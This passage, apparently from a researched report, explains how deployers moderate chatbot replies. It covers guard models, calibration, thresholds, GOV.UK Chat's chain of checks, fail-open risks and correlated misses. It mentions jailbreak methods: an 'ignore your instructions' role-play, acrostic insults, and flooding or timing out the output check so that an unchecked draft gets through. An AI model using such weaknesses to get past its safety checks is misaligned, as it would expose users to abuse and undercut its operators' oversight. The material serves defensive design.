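A deployer can also replace the categories in the template. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of a ban on all mention of cryptocurrencies. But the guard may apply an unfamiliar category poorly, as Roblox found when it tested a guard that had not been trained on examples of the company's policy.

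Guard models consider context more than word lists do, but certain words still mislead them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on chatbots. Three well-known guards were more likely to flag a prompt the more such words it contained, although the guard developed for the paper flagged none of the prompts. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, the guard model WildGuard classed every reclaimed use of three slurs as harmful. OpenAI's moderation service often gave such uses elevated scores for hate and harassment. A chatbot may therefore block a customer's message because she uses one of these slurs about herself, even if the policy makes an exception for reclaimed use.

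### The policy as a prompt

A deployer can also give the policy to a general LLM and ask whether a message breaks it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that staff can then change the rules by editing a sentence. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying written policies, for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

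These models are fairly accurate. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the version with 20 billion parameters has an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to chatbots. GPT-5 with reasoning, a far more powerful general model, scored 79.8% and 81.0%. But OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

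The compute required can grow with the length of the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral, a small guard model that accepts any policy, on a policy with ten categories. The team ran the model ten times for each post, once per category, and included the full policy every time.

A more serious weakness is that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter an LLM's decision about the same content, as *Case as Judge* (2026) warns. The paper instead proposes storing cases that people have already decided. Software finds the stored cases that closely resemble a new message and takes a vote among their labels, and staff change the policy by relabelling cases. This avoids the sensitivity to wording, but the deployer needs a good stock of cases before starting.

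### Speed and the case for reasoning

Customers wait while an output guardrail checks a reply, and the deployer pays for the computation. An LLM generates tokens one at a time, so a longer verdict takes longer. GLiGuard generates no tokens, and on one graphics processor it checked a short text in 26 milliseconds, while Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard-8B took 426. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. The number of tokens a guard generates can matter more than its size. Google's ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but generates only "Yes" or "No", and it took 85 milliseconds for a short text.

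GLiGuard's average F1 is close to that of the best guards Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with: 87.7% against 89.4% on users' prompts, and 82.7% against 84.1% on replies. But one of the four reply benchmarks, on which GLiGuard leads the next-best guard by 14 points, raises its average. Over the other three, it trails Qwen3Guard-8B by 6.5 points. It does worst on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, scoring 74.3% against WildGuard's 94.7%. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as an unsolved problem. This would be a serious fault for a bank called Virgin, whose own name could trigger the guard.

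Other developers have accepted slower guards in the hope of greater accuracy. GuardReasoner, for example, generates its reasoning before its verdict, about 285 tokens in all, while Llama Guard 3 generates about three. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards of both kinds on nine benchmarks and timed them in batches of eight messages. Qwen3Guard appears twice in the table because deployers can count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose).

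| Guard model | F1 on requests | F1 on replies | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 68.8% | 65.1% | 29 ms |
| WildGuard, 7B | 77.8% | 77.9% | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, strict | 76.6% | 81.1% | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, loose | 83.7% | 78.8% | 54 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 81.0% | 81.0% | 792 ms |
| RealGuard, 8B | 82.8% | 81.6% | 57 ms |

Two studies found GuardReasoner about eight points more accurate than Llama Guard 3. One of them, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), concluded that guards that reason significantly outperform those that only classify. It reported much longer times than the other study, 4,408 milliseconds for GuardReasoner and 111 for Llama Guard 3, so a deployer should not expect published times to hold on its own machines. In both studies, though, GuardReasoner took tens of times as long as Llama Guard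 3.

The accuracy gap doesn't prove that reasoning helps, because the two models were also trained on different examples. Qwen3Guard reaches scores similar to GuardReasoner's without reasoning and with half the parameters. It scores higher than GuardReasoner on both requests and replies when it uses its loose setting for requests and its strict setting for replies.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two versions of the same small Llama model, trained on the same examples. One writes its reasoning before the verdict, and the other writes only the verdict. The F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. When Na had GuardReasoner reason again about the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them, which suggests that the verdict is usually determined before the model starts to write. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters scored slightly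 higher than both versions, at 82.9%, using roughly a hundredth of the computation.

Na's controlled test used a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, and he concedes that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to show a benefit. He expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, such as a rule with conditions and exceptions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) extends his finding to guards that also judge images, where a model that gave only its verdict matched one that reasoned.

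Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning improves average accuracy, whereas Na did not. But when they set the threshold of a guard based on Llama-3-8B so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, the guard caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Na found a similar gap between his encoder and GuardReasoner, 44.8% against 10.1%. The two results are not fully independent, because both studies trained their guards on GuardReasoner's examples.

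Reasoning seems to cause this by pushing scores towards 0 or 1. In one of Chegini and colleagues' examples, the probability assigned to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. If a guard gives 99% to both its mistakes and its correct flags, no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered the strengths of each, but the deployer has to pay for the reasoning too.

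RealGuard and CoLaGuard, the model that Sai and colleagues built, are designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay of writing it out. Instead of generating words, each model feeds its internal state back into itself for a few steps. CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy in a thirteenth of the time. Its score fell from 83.8% to 80.9% when the team removed its six steps, although a model trained to use them would probably do worse without them. RealGuard-8B took fewer than two steps per message on average, so any reasoning the task needs is brief.

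For customer service, where nearly all replies are harmless and false alarms annoy people, the evidence favours a guard that gives its verdict directly. If staff want an explanation of a particular flag, another model can write one afterwards.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more offensive replies but also blocks more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how serious each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a reply is offensive, C_miss how serious it is to let an offensive reply through, and C_false how serious it is to block a harmless one.

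If the system flags the reply, it makes a mistake only when the reply is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it lets the reply through, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking a reply should be 0.5, the value GLiGuard uses. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold should be 1/51, or about 0.02, and the system should block a reply that is 98% likely to be harmless.

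Deployers can only estimate the harm these errors do. Most offensive replies embarrass the company in front of one customer, but DPD's reached hundreds of thousands of people. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot writes another answer, and more if the customer gives up. It can also embarrass the company publicly, as one did at Virgin Money.

The formula works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the messages scored at 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Many classifiers are overconfident. For example, perhaps only 70% of the messages they score at 0.99 are harmful.

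Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They take the classifier's confidence in each verdict, which is p if it flags the message and 1 − p if it doesn't, and sort the messages into groups, often ten, by confidence. In each group b, they compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct, and then average the gaps according to the number of messages n_b in each group:

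ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of messages. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

The deployer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled messages. If T is greater than 1, every score moves towards 0.5. With a T of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, and a score of 0.001 becomes 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would still flag only the first message, but at a threshold of 0.02 it would now flag the second one too.

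A threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. *UniGuard* (2026) sets its guard's confidence threshold so that the guard should decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three new benchmarks, a version without the paper's calibration method decided only 34% to 42% of cases. A company that had planned for its staff to review a fifth of messages would have needed them to review most.

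### Opposite errors on the same messages

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared classifiers on miss rates, false alarm rates and calibration. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and reduced every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The items include statements about groups of people, requests for dangerous help and descriptions of immoral acts. Six general LLMs answered the same multiple-choice question about each item. Four guard models judged the items in their own formats, except for the benchmark on immoral acts, which guard models are not meant to detect.

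Including harmless items matters because a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful ones. The table shows most of the results, along with those of gpt-5.4-mini, a commercial model that Hu tested for reference.

| Classifier | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
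| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard (guard model) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B (guard model) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

In the test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. For example, Llama flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents had been very hard but also freeing. OLMo missed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur but would cause serious trouble for a company if its customer-service chatbot said it.

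These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. In the original question, option A meant flagging the item and option B meant not flagging it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On the descriptions of immoral acts, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 5% or less to 73%. Rewording the instruction usually had less effect. A deployer who asks a general LLM to choose between two options should therefore test both orders before attributing errors to the model.

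The miss rates of 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma are averages over six benchmarks with about 600 harmful items, many of which have nothing to do with offensive language. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it misses most of the wide range of harms in BeaverTails. The averages are therefore not a good estimate of the share of insults or slurs that these guards would miss in deployment.

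Meta reports a miss rate of 6.9% and a false alarm rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on its own English test of replies. The miss rate is a fifth of Hu's, while the false alarm rate is similar. Meta's test uses the categories the guard was trained on, and Meta cautions that each guard should do better on a test that matches its own policy. Hu's miss rate may therefore be more realistic for deployers whose rules differ from Meta's. WildGuard's low miss rate is probably due in part to its training data, which overlap with one of the six benchmarks.

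All six general LLMs were overconfident, with calibration errors ranging from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama. Temperature scaling, with best values of T from 2.7 to 9.0, cut these errors to between a third and a sixth of their original size. Before scaling, the guard models were better calibrated, with an error of about 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general LLMs.

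A well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. OLMo's calibration error, 0.127, was almost as low as Qwen2.5-32B's, but OLMo missed over half the harmful items. Scaling can't fix this because it leaves the messages in the same order, from least to most suspicious. If OLMo gives a hateful statement a lower score than a harmless one, any threshold that catches the hateful statement will also block the harmless one.

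The order also determines how much human reviewers can help. Hu calculated the error rate when the model decides only the half of the items it is most confident about. Gemma's fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Few companies could afford to have people review half of all messages. When people reviewed a fifth, Gemma's error rate was still 12.6%.

### When offensive replies are rare

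Half the items in Hu's test are harmful, but almost none of the replies from a real customer-service chatbot are. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies, 100 of them offensive, and its classifier misses 20% of the offensive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Offensive replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 20 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

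The classifier blocks 10,079 replies, of which 80 are offensive, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. The same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 88% on a balanced test, but its F1 on this traffic is under 2%. For half of its flags to be right, it could raise a false alarm on only about one in 12,500 harmless replies.

Whether this classifier is worth using depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 50, the mistakes in the table add up to 9,999 + 20 × 50, or about 11,000 units. Without the classifier, 100 offensive replies would do 5,000 units of harm. The classifier blocks about 125 harmless replies for every offensive one it stops, so it reduces total harm only if a miss is at least 125 times as harmful as a false alarm.

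This is consistent with the earlier formula, which recommended a threshold of 0.02 for a cost ratio of 50, because the formula assumes scores calibrated on real traffic. On a balanced test, a calibrated score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that a reply is offensive. The chatbot's traffic has 9,999 harmless replies for each offensive one, so the odds fall by a factor of 9,999, to about 1 to 100. That is a probability of about 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the system should let the reply through. To use scores from the balanced test, the deployer would have to raise the threshold from 0.02 to 0.995.

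This correction is too pessimistic for most companies because it assumes that the harmless replies in real traffic resemble those in the test. Benchmarks contain many harmless texts chosen because they look harmful, whereas most of a delivery firm's replies are about parcels. The real false alarm rate could be well below 1%, and the deployer can estimate it easily by running the classifier on 100,000 past replies and having someone count the false alarms among those it flags. Nearly all the replies are harmless, so dividing that count by 100,000 gives a good estimate. Measuring the miss rate is much harder, because only about ten of those replies would be offensive.

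## How the checks are arranged around the chatbot

Any single classifier either misses some offensive replies or blocks many harmless ones, so deployers usually combine several kinds of checks, some before the model writes its reply and others after. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. It is a good example because its makers at the Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), have published much of its design and some of their reasons.

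By December 2026 the service was open to the public, but only in the government's mobile app. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people took part in a first pilot on the web and 641 in a second one in the app. GDS switched the chatbot on for app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, and those who signed in could opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). GDS's digital roadmap lists the chatbot as available, with an upgrade planned for March 2027. Government departments use a web version for testing, according to GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat*.

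### One message, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "I've just had a baby and lost my job. What can I claim? And honestly, what do you think of people who live on benefits?" The chatbot is meant to answer the first question, but the second could prompt it to insult people on benefits, who may soon include the user.

The software first searches the message for patterns typical of personal data, such as a row of 16 digits or an @ sign inside unbroken text. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the system's official transparency record from October 2025, explains that the software rejects any message with such a pattern and informs the user. This message has none, so it passes. If the user had added her email address, the software would have stopped the message before storing it or sending it to a model. A later check might also detect the address, but only after the system had saved it. Other deployers could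 check the message against a list of banned words at this point.

The next check looks for jailbreaks, which are messages or conversations written to make a model produce what it was set up to refuse. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (last updated in April 2026), an LLM reads the question and outputs a pass or a fail. The user's second question would probably pass because it is provocative but contains no trick. If she had told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and play a comedian who hates benefit claimants, the question would probably have failed.

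This check can detect an attack by its method, before the chatbot writes any harmful text. That helps when an attacker asks for a disguised insult, such as one spelled out by the first letters of each line, which a check on the reply might miss.

An LLM also sorts the message by what the user wants. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions about government guidance as examples. The model then picks one of a fixed set of response strategies. This routing can stop requests that the chatbot should not answer, even if they are neither attacks nor harmful. If the user had asked only for the chatbot's opinion of benefit claimants, she could have received a prepared reply instead of an opinion drafted by the model.

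Her actual message is harder to route because it contains two requests. If the router gives it a single label, the system must either turn away a new parent with a legitimate question or pass the provocation on to the answering model. Suppose it passes the provocation on.

Search software now looks for passages about maternity and unemployment benefits. GDS has already removed documents that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, which reduces more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. The checks on messages don't filter the source material. A shop whose chatbot searches customer reviews needs such a filter more than the government does, since official guidance rarely contains abuse. Filtering is not enough, though, because some models give more unsafe answers when they are given retrieved passages, even harmless ones.

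The model then drafts an answer, with instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance. Its training to refuse takes effect as it writes, so it can explain what the parent can claim and politely decline to judge claimants in the same reply. A guardrail that blocks the reply would also remove the explanation.

Finally, the output guardrail uses an LLM to compare the draft with a numbered list of rules. The LLM outputs "False" if the draft breaks none of them, or "True" and the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4". This is the only check on the words the user would see, so only it can stop unprompted insults like those from Tencent's Yuanbao. If the draft passes, the user receives it with links to the pages it came from.

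GDS describes this as a check on the model's response. Like Llama Guard, it would also need the user's message to catch a reply that merely agrees with a hateful remark.

The order of checks matters most when one of them rewrites the text. If a filter replaces a slur with asterisks, a hate classifier that runs later may miss the attack. Drupal, an open-source system for managing websites, therefore runs site-wide guardrails first, so they check the original message and the model's unedited reply. Running cheap checks first also saves money, since a message that fails one needs no further model calls.

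### Why GDS chose a single output check

In July 2024, GDS decided to add the output guardrail after red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) exposed several problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewording the prompt. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), which records the decision, compares three designs. One uses a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training on examples of the task.

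| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate LLM call for each rule | Transparent and flexible, and each rule can use a different model | More tokens, longer delays, higher costs and a greater risk of hitting the provider's limits |
| One LLM call for all the rules | Fewer tokens, faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt may fail |
| A fine-tuned model | Accurate and tailored to the task | Needs a large training set and retraining, and costs more to run |

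GDS chose to check all the rules in one call to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team had a deadline for its pilot, and its tests showed good accuracy with fewer tokens and less delay than the alternatives. But the record includes no accuracy figures, and the team acknowledged that it would have no evidence-based comparison without fine-tuning a model. The lower token use and shorter delay are therefore stronger reasons for the choice than the accuracy.

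An example shows where the savings come from. Suppose there are eight rules of 250 tokens each and a draft of 400 tokens. A combined check reads the rules and the draft once, which makes 2,400 tokens. Eight separate checks each read one rule and the whole draft:

8 × (250 + 400) = 5,200 tokens

The separate checks can run at the same time, but the system has to wait for the slowest. If each call has a 2% chance of being slow, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the eight is slow is:

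1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

Separate checks are easier to maintain because staff can change one rule and retest only that rule. In a combined prompt, a new sentence about political remarks might alter the model's verdicts on insults, so staff have to retest everything. The numbered verdicts restore some transparency by showing which rule the model applied. Staff can also paste the prompt into a testing tool and have the model explain its verdict, although an explanation written afterwards may not give the real cause.

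The team was more worried about false alarms than about misses. It wrote that failures to stop inappropriate messages were "acceptable in a closed pilot". That was reasonable for a small test, but not for a service that hundreds of thousands of people can use. *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that, before the web pilot, GDS strengthened its measures to detect and block harmful output, and warns that jailbreaks remain possible. Across the two pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that GDS counted.

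Outsiders can't judge the rules themselves. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the agency published the program's code but kept the prompts private because testing had shown that they would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not do. The public documents mention rules on personal data, illegal advice, political rhetoric, language and tone, but they don't show how the guardrail defines hate or whether it would let the chatbot repeat a slur from a complaint.

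### One model in several roles

The same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, most likely wrote the draft answers and checked them under different instructions. It is the only LLM DSIT lists, and DSIT gives its tasks as routing questions, writing answers and checking them. In the technical documentation, GDS describes a guardrail as "another call to the LLM". Elsewhere in the same record, DSIT writes that the draft passes through "another LLM", which sounds like a different model, but the only other model on its list, Amazon's Titan, converts text into numbers for the search.

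A separate call to the same model is still useful because the model only has to compare a finished text with a list of rules and no longer has to satisfy the user. If the call leaves out the conversation, a user who has prompted the chatbot to produce an insult has no direct way to influence the check.

Even though the checks are separate, a miss by one can make a miss by the other more likely. If Claude does not recognise a phrase as an insult to Travellers, for example, it may use the phrase in a draft and then approve it. A deployer therefore can't work out how many insults will reach users by multiplying the two miss rates, because that assumes the checks are statistically independent. The deployer has to measure how often both checks miss the same insult.

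The three roles also depend on the same supplier. An outage at Amazon's cloud service could stop all of them, and a new version of the model could change them all at once. According to a minister's written answer from March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the team worked on the guardrails with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute brings some outside scrutiny, although it belongs to the same department as GDS.

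GDS may have changed this arrangement since October 2025. Its *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), updated in March 2026, still describes the chatbot as running on the same LLM as Claude. That month, however, its lead product manager, Sam Dub, told a reader that the team uses smaller models wherever possible. A smaller Claude model would make somewhat different mistakes as a checker, but it would come from the same company and probably share much of the larger model's training data.

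A deployer can use another company's guard model to get a checker whose background differs from the answering model's. deepset, which makes the chatbot-building software Haystack, shows how to route messages through Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or IBM's Granite Guardian. But such a guard may apply the deployer's own rules badly, as several did with Roblox's policy. Of GOV.UK Chat's checks, the pattern check differs most from the answering model because it uses no model, but it looks only for personal data.

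### When a check gives no verdict

A check can also fail without making a wrong decision. The service behind it may be overloaded, or its result may arrive too late or in a form that the software can't read. The deployer has to choose in advance whether the system will then fail open, letting the message through unchecked to keep the chatbot available, or fail closed, stopping the message to protect users.

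DSIT states that users receive an answer only once it has passed the guardrails, which implies that the chatbot withholds the answer if the output check stops working. GDS decided in June 2024 that if the chatbot reached its provider's limit on calls per minute, the user would see a prepared error message, and staff would switch the service off by hand if a surge continued, according to its *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024). The team thought this very unlikely in a closed pilot and planned a better mechanism for the full launch. It also set up warnings for slow requests and for use above 80% of the limit, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*.

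A cautious deployer could handle each step as follows.

| Step | Typical failure | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | The program crashes, though it rarely times out because it needs no outside service | Stop the message |
| Jailbreak check | No verdict, or an unreadable one | Try once more, then ask the user to come back later |
| Routing | No label, or one that is not on the list | Ask the user to rephrase the question |
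| Retrieval | No relevant passages | Tell the user that there is no answer, and don't let the model answer from its training |
| The model's refusal training | An offensive draft, with no error signal | Rely on the output check |
| Output guardrail | No verdict, or an unreadable one | Withhold the draft |

A failure is most dangerous just after the model has finished its draft. If the whole LLM service is down, there is no draft to send, but if the chatbot reaches its limit between the answering call and the checking call, a program that treats a missing verdict as a pass would send the unchecked draft. An attacker might cause this by flooding the service or by asking for a reply so long that the check times out. Deployers can test for the fault by disabling the output guardrail on a private copy of the system and confirming that no answers get through.

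A company might let its jailbreak check fail open during a short outage because the model's training and the output guardrail remain in place. This is riskier than it seems, since an attacker may have caused the outage.

### Fixed messages and human help

When the output guardrail blocks a draft, the user receives a message instead. GDS considered naming the rule that the answer had broken, but chose one general message for every case. It conceded that the message would not at first be as well designed as the rest of the service.

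Naming the rule that blocked an answer would sometimes help a genuine user rephrase a question, but it would also help an attacker get around the rule. It could also confuse someone who asks about child benefit and is told that the chatbot's answer contained political rhetoric, because they did nothing wrong and wouldn't know what to change. A general message that says the chatbot can't answer and links to the relevant guidance serves most users better.

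Some systems present a block as a technical fault. Snyder, in answers to common questions about the business software company ServiceNow, writes that when a guardrail blocks an offensive summary, support staff see the message "There was an error summarizing your incident." Staff who believe this will naturally try again, and each new attempt could produce an offensive summary that the check misses.

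When a question is unclear or only partly covered by its guidance, GOV.UK Chat can ask the user to clarify, or give a partial answer that points to the nearest guidance, instead of refusing. With clarifying questions in place, GDS reported an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope. After a blocked draft, a deployer could also have the model try once more and check the new version, but the user would wait longer.

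As of March 2026, GOV.UK Chat could not hand users over to a person, although some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. GDS (2025) says it is exploring handover to departments' customer support. Commercial products already offer handover. For example, chatbots built with Helvia's software can pass on conversations that they should not handle alone.

Handover is especially useful after a false alarm, such as a blocked complaint that quotes a slur, but it requires enough staff. A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of a million replies would send staff about 10,000 conversations, which would take about 1,000 hours at six minutes each.

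### What the checks cost in time

A bare chatbot needs one LLM call per answer. A system that uses an LLM for the jailbreak check, the routing, the answer and the output guardrail needs at least four. If its provider allows 1,000 calls a minute, it can answer at most 250 questions a minute. The bill does not necessarily quadruple, because the calls differ in length. For example, the answering call has to include the retrieved passages.

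GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. GDS attributes the wait to prioritising accuracy, because the newest models were more powerful but slower. It does not report how much of the wait the guardrails cause. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026), a post by a company that sells software for routing network traffic, warns that three guards in a row can add several seconds. But in the tests of GLiGuard, even the slower of the small guard models took less than half a second per text, so using a general LLM as a guardrail may be slower as well as more expensive.

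People in the pilots found the delay acceptable, but they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. Running some steps simultaneously can save time without weakening any check. For example, the system can start searching for documents while the jailbreak check is still running and discard the results if the message fails, which wastes a little computation. The output guardrail can't start early because it needs the finished draft.

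### Showing an answer as it is written

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. If a guardrail has to check the whole answer before the user sees any of it, the chatbot can't stream that answer. Streaming tested well with GOV.UK Chat's users, but GDS wrote that it would have to redesign some of its guardrails before introducing it.

The original software did not suit streaming either. GDS's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) describes a background program that generates an answer to each stored question while the user waits. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes the loading state that the app shows during the wait.

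Let t be the time before the model starts to write, g the time it takes to write the answer, and c the time for the output check. With a check on the whole answer, the user sees the first words after:

t + g + c

GOV.UK Chat's average is 10.7 seconds. Suppose, as an invented split, that t is 3 seconds, g is 6 and c, the checking time, is 1.7. A faster guard model can save at most 1.7 seconds, so the user would still wait at least 9. To show words much earlier, the system has to release part of the answer before the model has finished it.

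The safest way to do this is to check the answer in segments and release each one only after it passes. With n segments of equal length, the first words appear after:

t + g/n + c

With six segments, the wait falls to 3 + 1 + 1.7 = 5.7 seconds. The last words still arrive after 10.7 seconds, as long as the system can check several segments at once.

Checking an answer in segments is less reliable than checking it whole because the guardrail must assess the beginning without the end. Suppose an answer starts, "People in your area often find this form difficult," and the next segment attributes the difficulty to their ethnicity. The guardrail can block the second segment, but the user has already read the first and sees the answer break off.

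False alarms may also increase. A correct answer about employment law might begin, "Some employers claim that mothers are unreliable," and continue, "It is illegal to reject you for that reason." A check that reads only the first sentence could block the answer.

The guardrail should at least recheck the earlier segments along with each new one, so that it can detect an insult that spans two of them. This takes more computation. For a 300-word answer split into six equal segments, the guardrail processes 50 words, then 100, and so on up to 300, for a total of 1,050 words. It also has to process the rules six times. Longer segments reduce the repetition and give the guardrail more context, but the user waits longer for the first words.

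Another remedy is to stream the answer immediately, check it in the background and delete it if it fails the check. In the example, the first words would appear after just over 3 seconds. But before an offensive answer disappears, the user may have read it or taken a screenshot, or a screen reader may have spoken it aloud. Deleting the answer therefore gives a company little protection against the kind of embarrassment DPD suffered.

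A deployer can also show users something else before the answer, such as links to the retrieved pages. GDS has already published those pages, so they need no output check. Some users will find what they need there, but the rest still have to wait for the answer.

In its roadmap, GDS plans to stream answers from March 2027, starting "as soon as the first part of the response is ready", but it does not say how the output check will change. For a public service, a few seconds' delay does less harm than an insult in the government's name. Showing links first, then each segment of the answer once it has been checked, would shorten the wait considerably without displaying any unchecked sentences.

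## Whether stacked checks miss the same messages

Deployers add a second check to catch offensive replies that the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of these replies, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same calculation to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always coincide, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

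Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and few deployers know where theirs falls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps.

### The probability of a joint miss

For two checks that judge the same messages, the exact formula is:

P(both miss) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and 1 if they always do. p1 × p2 is the joint miss rate under independence, and the rest of the formula corrects for overlap. The terms p1(1 − p1) and p2(1 − p2) are the variances of the two misses, which measure how much each varies from message to message. Multiplying ρ by the square root of their product gives the amount to add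 to p1 × p2.

If both checks miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. With a ρ of 0.5, the result is:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

So 5.5% of offensive replies reach customers, over five times as many as under independence. The table shows what happens to 1,000 offensive replies.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch the reply | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Only one check catches it | 180 | 90 | 0 |
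| Both checks miss it | 10 | 55 | 100 |

With a ρ of 0.5, the second check misses 10% of all offensive replies but 55 of the 100 that got past the first check. Testing it on a general set of messages would therefore greatly overstate its value as a backup.

The rate at which two checks miss the same message can never exceed the miss rate of the better check. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both err 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but this can rise to 5% if their errors overlap. A deployer who knows only the two separate rates could therefore be wrong about the joint rate by a factor of ten.

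### False alarms add up

In most systems a flag from either check blocks the reply, so a harmless reply has to pass both. Two checks that each flag 1% of harmless replies flag up to 2% between them, or 1.99% if their false alarms are independent. On a million harmless replies, two independent checks would raise 19,900 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for one check. Overlap helps the deployer here, because the second check adds no false alarms if both flag the same harmless replies.

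A deployer could instead block a reply only when both checks flag it. If the checks' errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 0.01%, but the system would miss 19% of offensive replies, because a miss by either check would let the reply through. That miss rate might be acceptable for mild rudeness, but not for slurs.

### Why misses coincide

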